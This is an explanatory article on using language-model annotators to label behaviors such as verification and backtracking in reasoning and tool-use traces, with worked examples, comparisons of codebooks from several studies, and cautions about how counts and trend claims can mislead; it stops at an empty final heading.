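# Using language models to label behaviors in reasoning and tool-use traces

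## What the labels describe and why language models assign them

Behavior annotation is a method for studying how a language model works through a problem. A reader marks places in the text the model wrote on the way to its answer where it did something of interest, such as checking a result or switching approaches. Researchers then count the marks and compare the counts, most often to support a claim about training, such as that a model checked its work more as training went on. The reader is usually a second language model because training produces far more text than people can read.

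A trace, or rollout, is everything a model produces in one attempt at a task, plus anything that outside tools returned. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that assigns the labels is called the annotator model.

### Where the traces come from

Most of these claims concern reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. The policy makes several attempts at a question, a program compares each final answer with the right one, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 attempts per question and turned the reward $r_i$ of each attempt into an "advantage" relative to its group of $G$ attempts:

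$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it is part of a clever check or a pointless detour.

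This reward depended only on the final answer, apart from a bonus for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. The reward did not directly credit checking, so an increase in checking would be a finding, but researchers could not detect it from the reward record. In the journal version of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically" during training. To test such a claim, researchers save copies of the policy at different points in training, called checkpoints, give each one the same questions and compare the traces.

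In tool-integrated reasoning, the trace also contains output from tools. The model writes code, an interpreter runs it, and the model continues after reading the output. *ToRL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning directly to this loop. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) represents such a trace as a sequence $(q, l_0, f_0, l_1, f_1, \dots)$, where $q$ is the question, $l_k$ is the model's text in turn $k$ and $f_k$ is the feedback from the tool. The system stops the model as soon as it completes a block of code, so that it cannot invent the output, and appends the real result before the next turn. Training allowed five turns of code at first and ten later, with a single reward at the end for the whole trace. The training update skips the feedback tokens because the model did not write them. Annotators need to make the same distinction, since an error message from a tool is not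 a behavior of the model, though the model's response to it may be.

A training run can produce too many traces for people to read. Each training step in *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or 512 traces, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million. Each trace could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run, and twice that towards the end. At ten minutes a trace, one person would need nearly 890,000 hours to read them all. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports a manual reading of all 900 of its traces, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long, but the DeepSeek-R1 run produced more traces than that in two steps.

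A few hundred traces per checkpoint are often enough to estimate a rate. But reading 300 traces from each of 20 checkpoints still takes 1,000 hours at the same pace, and the reading starts over whenever someone changes a definition. Agents that work for days add even more to read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single run of almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents that the main agent had delegated work to. They point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to such volumes.

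### The behaviors

A codebook defines the behaviors an annotator, human or machine, should look for, and gives examples and rules for borderline cases.

Verification means checking a result already reached against a condition in the problem, a second method or the output of a tool. Backtracking means abandoning a line of work and turning to another. Subgoal setting means naming an intermediate target before working on it, as when a model writes "first I need the volume" and then calculates it. Tool-driven self-correction means fixing an earlier error in response to a tool's output. *ReTool* (2025) reports a clear example, in which the policy learned to repair code that would not run, although its training data contained no explicit examples of such repairs.

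Both parts of that last definition matter. Xue and colleagues reproduce a trace in which the interpreter returned the areas of a solid's faces as nested square roots so long that the system cut them off. The model rewrote its code to simplify the expressions and reached the right answer. The tool's output clearly prompted the change, but the model had no error to correct, because its first code was unwieldy rather than wrong.

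### A worked trace

The task in this invented example is to count the integers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 15. Excluding multiples of 15, there are 267 multiples of 3 and 134 multiples of 5, so the right answer is 401.

In turn 1 the model writes that there are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of 15, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. It adds "let me check this another way" and writes a line of code:

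`sum(1 for n in range(1, limit + 1) if (n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0) and n % 15 != 0)`

The model never defined `limit`, so the interpreter returns a NameError. In turn 2 the model sets `limit` to 1,000 and runs the code again, which returns 401. In turn 3 it observes that subtracting 66 once only stops the multiples of 15 from being counted twice, while the task excludes them altogether. The 66 therefore has to be subtracted twice: 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401. The model answers 401.

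| Turn | Move | Label under the definitions above | What another careful reader might record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts three sets of multiples and combines them into 467 | None, since the model names no target in advance | Subgoal setting: the model splits the problem into smaller counts |
| 1 | Writes code to test 467; the code crashes | Verification, announced but not yet carried out | A full instance of verification, or none at all |
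| 2 | Defines the missing name and reruns the code, which returns 401 | Tool-driven self-correction; the check from turn 1 now takes place | A second verification, and ordinary debugging |
| 3 | Finds that 66 must come off twice and replaces 467 with 401 | Tool-driven self-correction | Backtracking |

All the readings in the last column are reasonable, and published instructions to annotators support several of them. Under the prompt in *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a behavior counts only if it concretely contributes to the reasoning, so an annotator could fairly leave the crashed check in turn 1 without a label. Whether turn 3 counts as backtracking depends on the definition. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) includes going back to an earlier stage to correct mistakes, which fits turn 3 well. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) requires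 the model to decide to change its approach, but in turn 3 the approach stays the same while one term changes.

Two readers could settle these questions differently. The first follows the third column and records one verification, two self-corrections and nothing else. The second counts the crashed check and the successful one separately, dismisses the NameError as debugging, and accepts the looser senses of subgoal setting and backtracking, which gives two verifications, one self-correction, one subgoal and one backtrack. Both readers find verification and self-correction in the trace, but their counts differ for all four behaviors.

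Much of the literature gives no figure for how often this happens with real traces. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reviews earlier schemes for describing the structure of reasoning traces and finds that none included a test of agreement between annotators.

A search for telltale phrases is consistent and takes almost no compute. *DeepSeek-R1* includes evidence of this kind, a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training. But such a search can report behaviors that are absent and miss ones that are present. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), which compares keyword matching with the labels of several language models, includes "another way" in its keyword list for backtracking. In the worked trace that phrase introduces a check, so the search reports backtracking in turn 1, where no reading would support it. It finds nothing in turn 3, the only turn that could arguably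 be labeled backtracking. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, had the same problem when they searched agent transcripts for refusals using the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading by hand revealed clear refusals with no obvious keyword, and they concluded that they needed a more sophisticated method.

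The main argument for using a language model is that it can take context into account, for example by detecting that "another way" leads into a test of 467. Its labels can still be wrong. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model, is some evidence of reliability but does not establish validity. For that, they want the labels compared with a ground truth, usually an expert's judgment.

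### From definition to trend claim

A claim such as "backtracking doubled during training" depends on several steps. Someone defined backtracking, an annotator applied the definition to traces, someone turned the labels into a rate for each checkpoint, and someone read a trend off the rates. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from the social sciences that separates the first steps. It starts from a background concept, such as the various things people mean by "checking one's work". An explicit definition narrows this to a systematized concept. A measurement instrument then produces the measurements. Here the instrument consists of the codebook, the annotator model with its prompt, and the counting rule. The separation matters because people who disagree about whether turn 3 of a trace is backtracking may disagree about what backtracking is, and improving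 the annotator won't settle that.

A label's definition may not match the claim it is used to support. Xue and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label traces from two trained models and reported error correction in 38.0% of the traces from their own model, against 25.8% for ReTool. For this label, Claude had to judge whether the model wrote another code block when the previous one had bugs. Turn 2 of the worked trace qualifies, but turn 3 would not qualify by itself because it repairs the mathematics without any code. The percentages may measure debugging well, but they don't show that the models noticed faults in their reasoning.

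When an annotator applies a definition, it misses some real cases, which lowers its sensitivity, and labels some things that are not cases, which lowers its specificity. These two errors need separate checks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used language models to search agent logs for specific behaviors, then examined a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This shows how many of the flags were right, but not how many cases the search missed, because the missed cases are in the unflagged logs.

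Calculating a rate from labels requires a counting rule and a sample. The presence rate is the share of traces that show a behavior at least once. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses this rule, counting a behavior once per response however often it recurs. Density is the number of instances per step or per fixed amount of text. The two readers above would give the worked trace the same presence value for verification, but their densities would differ by a factor of two. The unit of annotation, the piece of text that receives a label (a whole trace, a turn, or a sentence), affects density in the same way.

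Xue and colleagues also found cross verification in 86.0% of their model's traces and 82.4% of ReTool's, but with 200 traces from each model, sampling alone could shift that difference by about 7 points in either direction. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), where GPT-5 assigns one of eight labels to each stretch of reasoning, likewise keeps only correct responses. This selection may suit the purpose, but the resulting rates describe successful attempts rather than the policy's attempts in general.

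This kind of selection distorts conclusions most at the last link, when researchers infer a trend from rates. They often plot the rates against training steps, and *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) does so for four behaviors. Throughout training, a policy might verify in 20% of its correct solutions to easy questions and 60% of its correct solutions to hard ones. If 90% of its correct traces early in training answer easy questions, the overall rate is 24%. If it later solves more hard questions and the mix becomes half and half, the rate is 40%. The plot would show a steep rise in verification, although the policy verifies as often as before in its correct solutions to each kind of question.

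Self-correction also requires an error, so its rate can rise because the policy writes worse code. If the share of traces with a bug rises from 20% to 40% and the policy consistently fixes the bug in half of those traces, the self-correction rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

Annotator mistakes can produce the same pattern. If the annotator misses the same share of cases at every checkpoint, every measured rate will be too low, but this alone cannot create a rise. Differential error, where the annotator's error rate differs between the checkpoints being compared, can. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. A late checkpoint may write longer traces than an early one, in a different style. It seems fair to count that as a new context, even though the questions, codebook and annotator model are unchanged.

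## Taking behavior definitions from theory and earlier studies

A research team can choose its labels before reading any traces by taking behaviors from psychology, early work on problem solving by computer, or another group's study of language models. This saves work and gives the team results to compare with its own, but the annotator labels only the behaviors in the codebook. A behavior missing from the codebook could become three times as common during training without changing any number the team reports.

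### Four behaviors in a number game

Gandhi and colleagues wanted to explain why reinforcement learning improves some language models a lot and others hardly at all. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game has a limited number of possible moves and requires little mathematical knowledge, so a difference between two models probably reflects how they search for an answer.

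The researchers trained two small base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 250 steps, with four attempts at each problem. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

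To find out what Qwen was doing differently, Gandhi and colleagues counted four behaviors: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting, and backward chaining, which means starting from the desired result and working out what would have to come before it. Their theoretical reason for choosing these behaviors is that expert human problem solvers use them, and that all four depart from the linear deductions language models usually write. Their practical reason is that the behaviors are well defined and easy to spot in a model's output.

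The team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, four questions about each trace, one per behavior, with examples of what to look for. The model returned the number of distinct occurrences of each behavior, and the team averaged these counts over traces. They describe the method as reliable but report no comparison with human labels in the main text or appendices.

By these counts, Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Before training, Qwen also showed more of all four behaviors than Llama did, even the far larger Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the behaviors caused the improvement.

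The priming experiments address that problem. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the models on 1,000 Countdown examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to use certain behaviors and avoid the rest. One set of examples used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behavior, and one used all four behaviors. Llama primed in this way improved about as much as Qwen. Two control sets contained no reasoning. One left the chain of thought empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the examples with all four behaviors. Llama stayed at roughly 30–35% with either control, so extra length alone did not produce the gain. Another set showed all four behaviors but only wrong answers, and it worked as well as the set with right answers.

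A program scored the answers in these experiments, so their main result holds even if GPT-4o-mini miscounted the behaviors. The team also found that training a Llama model primed with all four behaviors increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two. This finding is less secure because it depends on GPT-4o-mini's counts.

Every behavioral set included backtracking, so the experiments can't show whether verification would have been enough without it. The placeholder text also contained no attempts at the game, so Llama's gains from the behavioral sets might have come partly from seeing Countdown arithmetic. The team's last experiment partly addresses this. They trained Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text rich in the four behaviors, or on the same amount of text with few of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Only the model trained on the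 behavior-rich text caught up with Qwen. The comparison is imperfect because the model that rewrote the documents for training had explicit instructions to include the behaviors in one version and no such instructions for the other.

### Adding rules about what does not count

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) extended this list to study a 15-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Because the four behaviors cover only a small part of a trace, it added labels for setting up the problem, ordinary forward reasoning, giving the final answer, and non-productive steps that repeat something already established. GPT-5.4 split each trace into steps and gave each step exactly one label.

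When each step can have only one label, neighboring labels need boundaries. Under the team's rules, a step counts as verification only if it tests a result the model already has. If the test fails and the model switches approach, the switch is a separate step and counts as backtracking. Backtracking consists of noting in the trace that something failed and then turning to an alternative. A step counts as subgoal setting only if the model writes out the intermediate target before working on it. A step that is just the next calculation counts as forward reasoning.

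On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, verification rose from 5.3% of steps before training to 8.1% after it, and backtracking rose from 5.6% to 6.4%. Non-productive steps fell from 21.4% to 14.2%. Because the shares have to add up to 100%, a fall in one label raises others. Among productive steps alone, verification still rose clearly, from 6.7% to 9.4%, but backtracking barely changed, from 7.1% to 7.5%. The number of steps per trace stayed about the same, so the model still backtracked slightly more often per trace.

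One rule may also distort the verification figures. After labeling a step, GPT-5.4 had to check whether the step's conclusion appeared earlier in the trace and, if so, change the label to non-productive, even if the step looked like verification. A recalculation that confirms an earlier answer could therefore lose its verification label, while one that overturns the answer would keep it. As a policy becomes more accurate, more of its checks will confirm its earlier answers, so measured verification could fall even if the policy checks as often as before. Measured verification rose in this study anyway, so the rule may have hidden part of the increase. A comparison with human labels could show how often verification steps were relabeled, but Pardinas and colleagues report none.

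### Twenty-eight elements from cognitive science

A team can also build a longer list of behaviors from theory. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, argue that the same model can seem capable or incapable depending on which part of reasoning a study examines. They collected 28 elements of reasoning from decades of research. Some are properties that valid reasoning has throughout, such as logical coherence. Others are ways of monitoring one's own thinking, ways of organizing knowledge (by cause or by time, for example), and operations such as verification and backtracking.

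The definitions draw on computer science as well as studies of the human mind. For backtracking, Li and colleagues cite work from 1971 and describe a computer search procedure in which a system that reaches a dead end returns to its latest decision point. The elements also don't correspond one to one with the behaviors on the shorter lists. Subgoal setting, for example, falls partly under managing goals and partly under breaking a problem into smaller ones, so figures for it from a study using the four behaviors can't be compared directly with figures from a study using the 28 elements.

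The longer list also separates elements that a shorter one might merge. For example, verification means checking whether a particular step or conclusion is right ("that isn't 32"), while evaluation means judging whether the reasoning as a whole is making progress ("this approach is too slow").

For each element, the team wrote a definition, signs to look for, worked examples and a scoring guide, and revised them using a pilot set of human reasoning traces. GPT-4.1 then marked the relevant spans in each trace and scored every element as absent (0), partially present (1) or present (2). The team applied this method to about 192,000 traces from 18 models. They also compared models with people on 30 problems, using 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

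After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in the models' traces than in the human ones. Li and colleagues point out that people thinking aloud often skip steps they have practiced well, which could explain part of the gap. The instructions could also contribute, because the team refined them on human reasoning and GPT-4.1 may respond differently to the fuller prose that models write. Human labels on a sample from each group would help tell these explanations apart.

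Some elements are not useful for tracking change during training because they are nearly always present and have little room to rise. Logical coherence, for example, averaged 1.90 out of 2 in the models' traces on the shared problems.

### One passage under three codebooks

All three studies have labels called verification and backtracking, with these definitions:

| Study | Verification | Backtracking |
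|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Systematically checking intermediate results; the text compares an outcome with the criteria for a solution | Explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error; the text contradicts and replaces earlier steps |
| Pardinas and colleagues | Checking a computed result against a known condition, excluding any change of course that follows and any conclusion already reached | Acknowledging that a step or approach failed, then turning to an alternative |
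| Li and colleagues | Checking whether steps and conclusions meet criteria set in advance | Revisiting and correcting earlier lines of reasoning |

The definitions sound similar. In the invented passage below, a model plays the Countdown game described above, trying to reach 32 using 25, 30, 3 and 4. V stands for verification and B for backtracking.

| Step | Gandhi | Pardinas | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
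| 1. 30 + 25 = 55, and 55 − 3 × 4 = 43. | – | – | – |
| 2. That isn't 32. | V | V | V |
| 3. Adding the large numbers won't work, so I'll subtract them. | B | B | B |
| 4. 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 9, and 9 × 4 = 36. | – | – | – |
| 5. Wait, 5 + 3 is 8, so that gives 8 × 4 = 32. | B or – | – | B |
| 6. That matches the target, and I've used each number once. | V | V | V |
| 7. In another order: 30 + 3 = 33, 33 − 25 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32 again. | V or – | – | V |
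| Total | 2–3 V, 1–2 B | 2 V, 1 B | 3 V, 2 B |

The codebooks differ on steps 5 and 7. In step 5, as in turn 3 of the earlier worked trace, the model fixes a mistake but keeps its approach. This can count as backtracking under Li and colleagues' definition but not under Pardinas and colleagues'. Gandhi and colleagues describe backtracking in two ways, and step 5 fits only one, because it replaces an earlier step without revising the approach.

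In step 7, the model recalculates an answer it already has. Li and colleagues give recounting as an example of verification, so their verification label applies. Pardinas and colleagues would label the step non-productive because its conclusion has already appeared. Under Gandhi and colleagues' definitions, the step checks a result, but against an earlier calculation rather than the criteria for a solution.

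Differences in definitions can change what a study concludes about training. If a policy learns to end every trace with a recalculation like step 7, one team would report more verification and another would report more wasted steps, and both would have applied their codebook correctly. If a short definition leaves the case open, the label depends on the annotator model, and the published counts don't show which label it chose. Researchers can find such cases by trying the codebook on a few awkward passages before the main run, then add a written rule for labeling them.

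Even with identical definitions, the published figures would not be comparable because the studies measure behaviors differently. For this passage, Gandhi and colleagues' method would count two or three verifications, while Pardinas and colleagues' method would report verification as two of seven steps, or 29%. Li and colleagues would give verification a single score, probably 2, however many checks there were. A rise within one study can still mean something if its codebook stays the same, but a difference between two studies might come entirely from their methods.

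### What a fixed list gains and what it misses

The strongest argument for a fixed list is that a team can use it for more than counting. Gandhi and colleagues used the same four behaviors to describe traces, to instruct Claude for the priming sets, and to search 200,000 mathematical documents for natural examples. This let them test whether the behaviors help, whereas counting alone would have shown only a correlation. Choosing the list in advance also makes a team less likely to mistake chance for a real effect. With enough candidate behaviors, some will become more common during training by chance, and a team that picks its labels after seeing the results may pick those.

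The theory behind a list can justify including a behavior, but it offers less assurance that nothing important is missing. Gandhi and colleagues say their list of four behaviors is incomplete and suggest adding analogies and recognizing what one does and doesn't know. Li and colleagues' results support the second suggestion. The only elements that appeared more often in human traces than in model traces were self-awareness and awareness of one's circumstances. A study limited to the original four behaviors would have missed this difference, as well as the fall in non-productive steps, which was the largest change in these categories that Pardinas and colleagues report.

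If each new study borrows its behaviors from the last, or chooses them because they are easy to identify, the field will keep learning about the same few. Li and colleagues reviewed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 46% examined the ordering of steps, while only 9% looked at backward chaining. Behaviors can also become harder to identify as training continues, as when Qwen gradually stopped putting its checks into words.

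These lists also fit mathematics better than tool use. In Countdown, the question gives the target, so a model can check an answer by comparing two numbers. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviors to depend on the task and leave coding to future work. Pardinas and colleagues trained their model on code and function calling but labeled its reasoning only on competition mathematics. Li and colleagues adapted an existing classification of problems and dropped the one type that requires repeated interaction with an environment.

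Definitions taken from earlier work can miss behaviors specific to tool use, as the repair of the NameError in the earlier worked trace shows. The repair is probably forward reasoning, the default label, under the rules of Pardinas and colleagues, because the model doesn't change its approach. It could be backtracking under the definition of Li and colleagues, but none of the 28 elements would record that an error message prompted it. Tool-driven self-correction could therefore become common during training and appear in the results only as a small increase in other behaviors, such as forward reasoning or backtracking.

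The steps in a default category are therefore worth checking. A team that reads a sample of them, from both early and late checkpoints, may notice a behavior missing from its list. It can then add a label and annotate all the checkpoints again, or replace the borrowed list with categories derived from the traces.

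## Deriving behavior categories from the traces themselves

A team can derive categories from its own traces instead of borrowing them, which qualitative researchers call inductive coding. Someone reads a sample of traces, describes what stands out, merges descriptions that mean the same thing, and defines each remaining category. The team then labels fresh traces, revises the definitions to cover what they missed, and repeats this until new traces produce no new categories.

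Recent studies use language models for much of this work. The studies differ in which traces the model compares, how they shorten the list of categories, and when they stop, and each choice affects what the codebook can include.

### Revising a list until it separates two models

*Your thoughts tell who you are* automates the whole cycle with a method called LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT). LOT aims to describe how two reasoning models differ, and is tested by whether a simple program can use its categories to tell which model wrote a trace. The model that reads the traces is Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

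1. Llama compares two traces that answer the same question, one from each model. It sees which model wrote which, but only under neutral code names such as "Omelet". It lists the traits that differ, with a definition and an example for each.
2. Llama labels 40 more pairs with this list. In one version of the method it records whether each trait is present. In the other it goes through the trace sentence by sentence and counts the traits.
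3. A program fits a logistic regression, which predicts the source model from the labels.
4. The program predicts the source of new traces. When it gets a pair wrong, Llama sees the right answer and proposes traits that the list lacks. The process then returns to step 2 with the longer list.
5. The process stops after 20 rounds in a row without a change to the list, or after using twice as many samples as the training set contains.

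If $x_c$ is the value of trait $c$ in a trace, the regression estimates the probability that model A wrote it as

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_c w_c x_c)}}$$

The program learns the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b$ from the labeled traces. If one trait has a weight of 1.5 and the other terms sum to zero, a trace with that trait has an 82% probability of coming from model A.

The team collected 24,444 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and coding questions. On traces kept out of training, LOT identified the source 80–100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, when the models differed substantially in size, base model or specialty. The team also had Llama label the traces with the four behaviors of Gandhi and colleagues and fitted the same kind of regression to those labels. For models of different sizes, LOT was more accurate than this fixed list by 11.7% on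 average.

Another experiment makes it possible to separate the effect of the list from the effect of counting. The team compared one model, AceReason-Nemotron-14B, with five others on five datasets. Averaging the 25 published accuracies for each method gives this:

| What Llama records | Four fixed behaviors | LOT's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 60% | 72% |
| Counts | 77% | 85% |

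The new categories help in both rows, but counting the four old behaviors works better than recording whether the new ones are present. Some of the gain from counting could come from length, since longer traces usually have higher counts. The comparison also favors LOT because it builds a separate list for each pair of models and can keep adding to it.

Some of the habits LOT found are a stronger argument for it than its accuracy. On a code-understanding benchmark, Phi-4-reasoning-plus spent many more steps than AceReason checking that its answer was in the required format, although both models were right about 84% of the time. An annotator with a single verification label might count all of these checks as verification. Outcome rewards depend on a program being able to extract the answer, so reinforcement learning could easily encourage this habit. A reported rise in verification might then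 consist partly of format checks, and to find out, a team would need a codebook that separates them from other verification.

LOT still draws somewhat on earlier theory. The instructions for Llama include Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviors as examples, though Llama is told not to limit itself to them.

### What a comparison can and can't find

Categories that separate two models don't necessarily describe how either one reasons. If both models verify their work equally often, verification doesn't help tell them apart, so LOT may leave it out. LOT can also miss real differences, because it stops once it has enough traits to classify the traces. Its developers say they can't guarantee a complete set of traits.

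A trait can also distinguish two models without helping either one solve problems. The largest Qwen3 model wrote out the structures of molecules more often than the smaller ones, but its odds of answering correctly were 0.43 times as high when it did.

To test whether the traits affect accuracy, the developers had smaller Qwen3 models edit their own traces on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model summarized its traces, added steps associated with right answers, removed steps associated with wrong ones, and expanded the summaries back into full traces. Accuracy rose by 3.3–5.7% for three of the four models. The fourth lost accuracy because summarizing alone damaged its traces, although editing recovered some of the loss. The experiment is decent evidence that the traits as a group affect accuracy, but it doesn't show which ones do, because each edit could change several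 at once.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, compared successes with failures instead. In agentic search, a model answers a question by querying a search engine repeatedly and reading the results. They chose 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash explained why one attempt succeeded and the other failed, then extracted the behaviors behind the success from its explanation. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro merged the results and discarded narrow ones. Four behaviors remained:

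- Information verification means checking results across several sources and citing evidence.
- Authority evaluation means judging how credible sources are and resolving conflicts between them.
- Adaptive search means changing the search strategy in response to earlier results.
- Error recovery means recognizing and correcting earlier mistakes.

A language model read each full trace, including the search results, and answered yes or no for each behavior, so a behavior's reported frequency is the share of traces judged to contain it. Across four models and three benchmarks, the models that performed better showed the behaviors more often, but the categories came from two of those four models.

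The larger problem is that every success came from Gemini and every failure from Qwen, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a behavior helps a search succeed or is just something Gemini does. Other figures from Jin and colleagues allow a rough check within one model. They collected many more Gemini traces for training, and report how often each behavior occurred in a random sample, where 40% of the answers were right, and in a sample with only right answers. For error recovery on web tasks, the rates were 36.2% in the random sample and 28.0% in the sample with only right answers. If $w$ is the rate in traces with wrong answers, then $36.2 = 0.4 \times 28.0 + 0.6w$, so $w$ is about 42%.

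| Behavior | Gemini traces with right answers | Gemini traces with wrong answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 86% | 62% |
| Authority evaluation | 52% | 36% |
| Adaptive search | 53% | 52% |
| Error recovery | 28% | 42% |

Only the first two behaviors are clearly more common when Gemini succeeds. Error recovery is more common when it fails, probably because hard questions produce more errors to recover from. Comparing right and wrong attempts by the same model at the same question would remove most of the effect of question difficulty.

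The training experiments make a better case that the behaviors are useful. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on Gemini traces that showed all four, then applied reinforcement learning. Its average score on the web benchmarks reached 22.3, against 20.0 after fine-tuning on traces with correct answers and 13.9 with no fine-tuning. (The traces with all four behaviors were also longer, which may have helped.)

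Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning did not make the behaviors more common. Error recovery fell from 39.7% to 11.2% of Qwen's traces, and information verification and authority evaluation also fell. A list built from a stronger model's successes can evidently miss behaviors that the model being trained learns to use more often. Comparing early and late checkpoints on the same questions is a better way to support a claim about training. Including a few checkpoints from the middle of the run could also reveal habits that appear and then fade.

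### Merging the descriptions

Even a modest sample produces far more descriptions than anyone can use as labels. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read traces from three models and propose contrasts between ways of reasoning, such as "top-down" and "bottom-up", which produced 4,057 contrasts. A second model converted each contrast into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and a clustering program repeatedly merged the closest groups.

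The program chose the number of groups using a silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own group than to the nearest other group. This produced six groups, including one about what a model focuses on when verifying. The most central contrast in each group became that group's category. For each contrast, GPT-4o then described both sides and assigned every trace to one of them.

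Grouping behaviors into contrasts shortens the list, but it suits some questions better than others. Each trace has to fall on one side of each contrast, so the results describe styles of reasoning and can't show that one policy verified twice as often as another. A rare behavior may also be absorbed into a larger group. The categories also depend on where the traces come from. Safety benchmarks, for example, produced a contrast between preventing risks and engaging with them. Clustering each checkpoint's traces separately could produce lists that can't be compared, so a team should pool the traces first and use one list for all checkpoints.

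People can do the merging instead. Cemri and colleagues (2025) built MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems of several cooperating agents. They used grounded theory, in which researchers develop categories by repeatedly reading and comparing their material. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they analyzed more than 200 traces from seven agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a larger set of 1,642 traces to which a language model has since applied the taxonomy.

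Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) also used grounded theory in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, but they started their taxonomy, Act-ONOMY, from sentences in which researchers describe what their agents do. A language model extracted 780 such sentences from 35 peer-reviewed papers. The team reserved seven papers for testing and dropped eight that were off topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers.

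The codebook started with six broad actions from an existing framework for language agents. For each sentence, a language model suggested an existing category or a new one, and one of six reviewers accepted the suggestion, renamed it, proposed another or discarded the sentence. The codebook grew to 13 actions before the team merged and reorganized the categories. The final version has 10 actions, such as planning, evaluating and reflecting, divided into 46 subactions and 120 "leaf" categories.

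Little evidence supports the finest categories. The final codebook keeps 158 sentences as examples, or about 1.3 per leaf, and some subactions come from theory and have no example. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that papers may emphasize what agents are designed to do and leave out behavior that only shows up in traces.

### Testing coverage

The simplest test of coverage is to label traces that weren't used to build the codebook and measure how much of the text fits none of the categories. LOT's counting prompt already has a tag for such sentences. A training study should report the share of text with this tag at each checkpoint. If the share rose from 10% early in training to 25% late in training, the codebook would describe the later policy less well than the earlier one.

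A rough calculation shows how many traces to read. If a behavior occurs in a share $p$ of traces, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen traces all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$ and $n = 60$, this is just under 5%, so 60 fresh traces have a better than 95% chance of including any given behavior that is at least this common, though a reader still has to notice it. The sample should include late checkpoints, where new behavior is most likely.

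When Gao and colleagues tried their codebook on papers they had set aside, they found no new actions, and the new subactions were minor variations. New leaf categories kept appearing, however, among 3,455 descriptions from another 211 papers. The upper levels seem nearly complete for how researchers write about agents, but covering what agents do is a harder test.

Applying a codebook to a different kind of system is harder still. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compared MAST with failures among agents that each keep their own private information. Some of these failures had no counterpart in MAST, and three of MAST's categories could not occur because they assume a shared process. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure in which agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which fits no single MAST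 category well. A codebook could similarly stop fitting a policy that gains a new tool partway through training.

To measure the trend itself, the team should also fix the definitions first and then estimate the rates on held-out traces, which the proposing model was not given. Otherwise it may mistake chance differences for real ones.

### Testing stability

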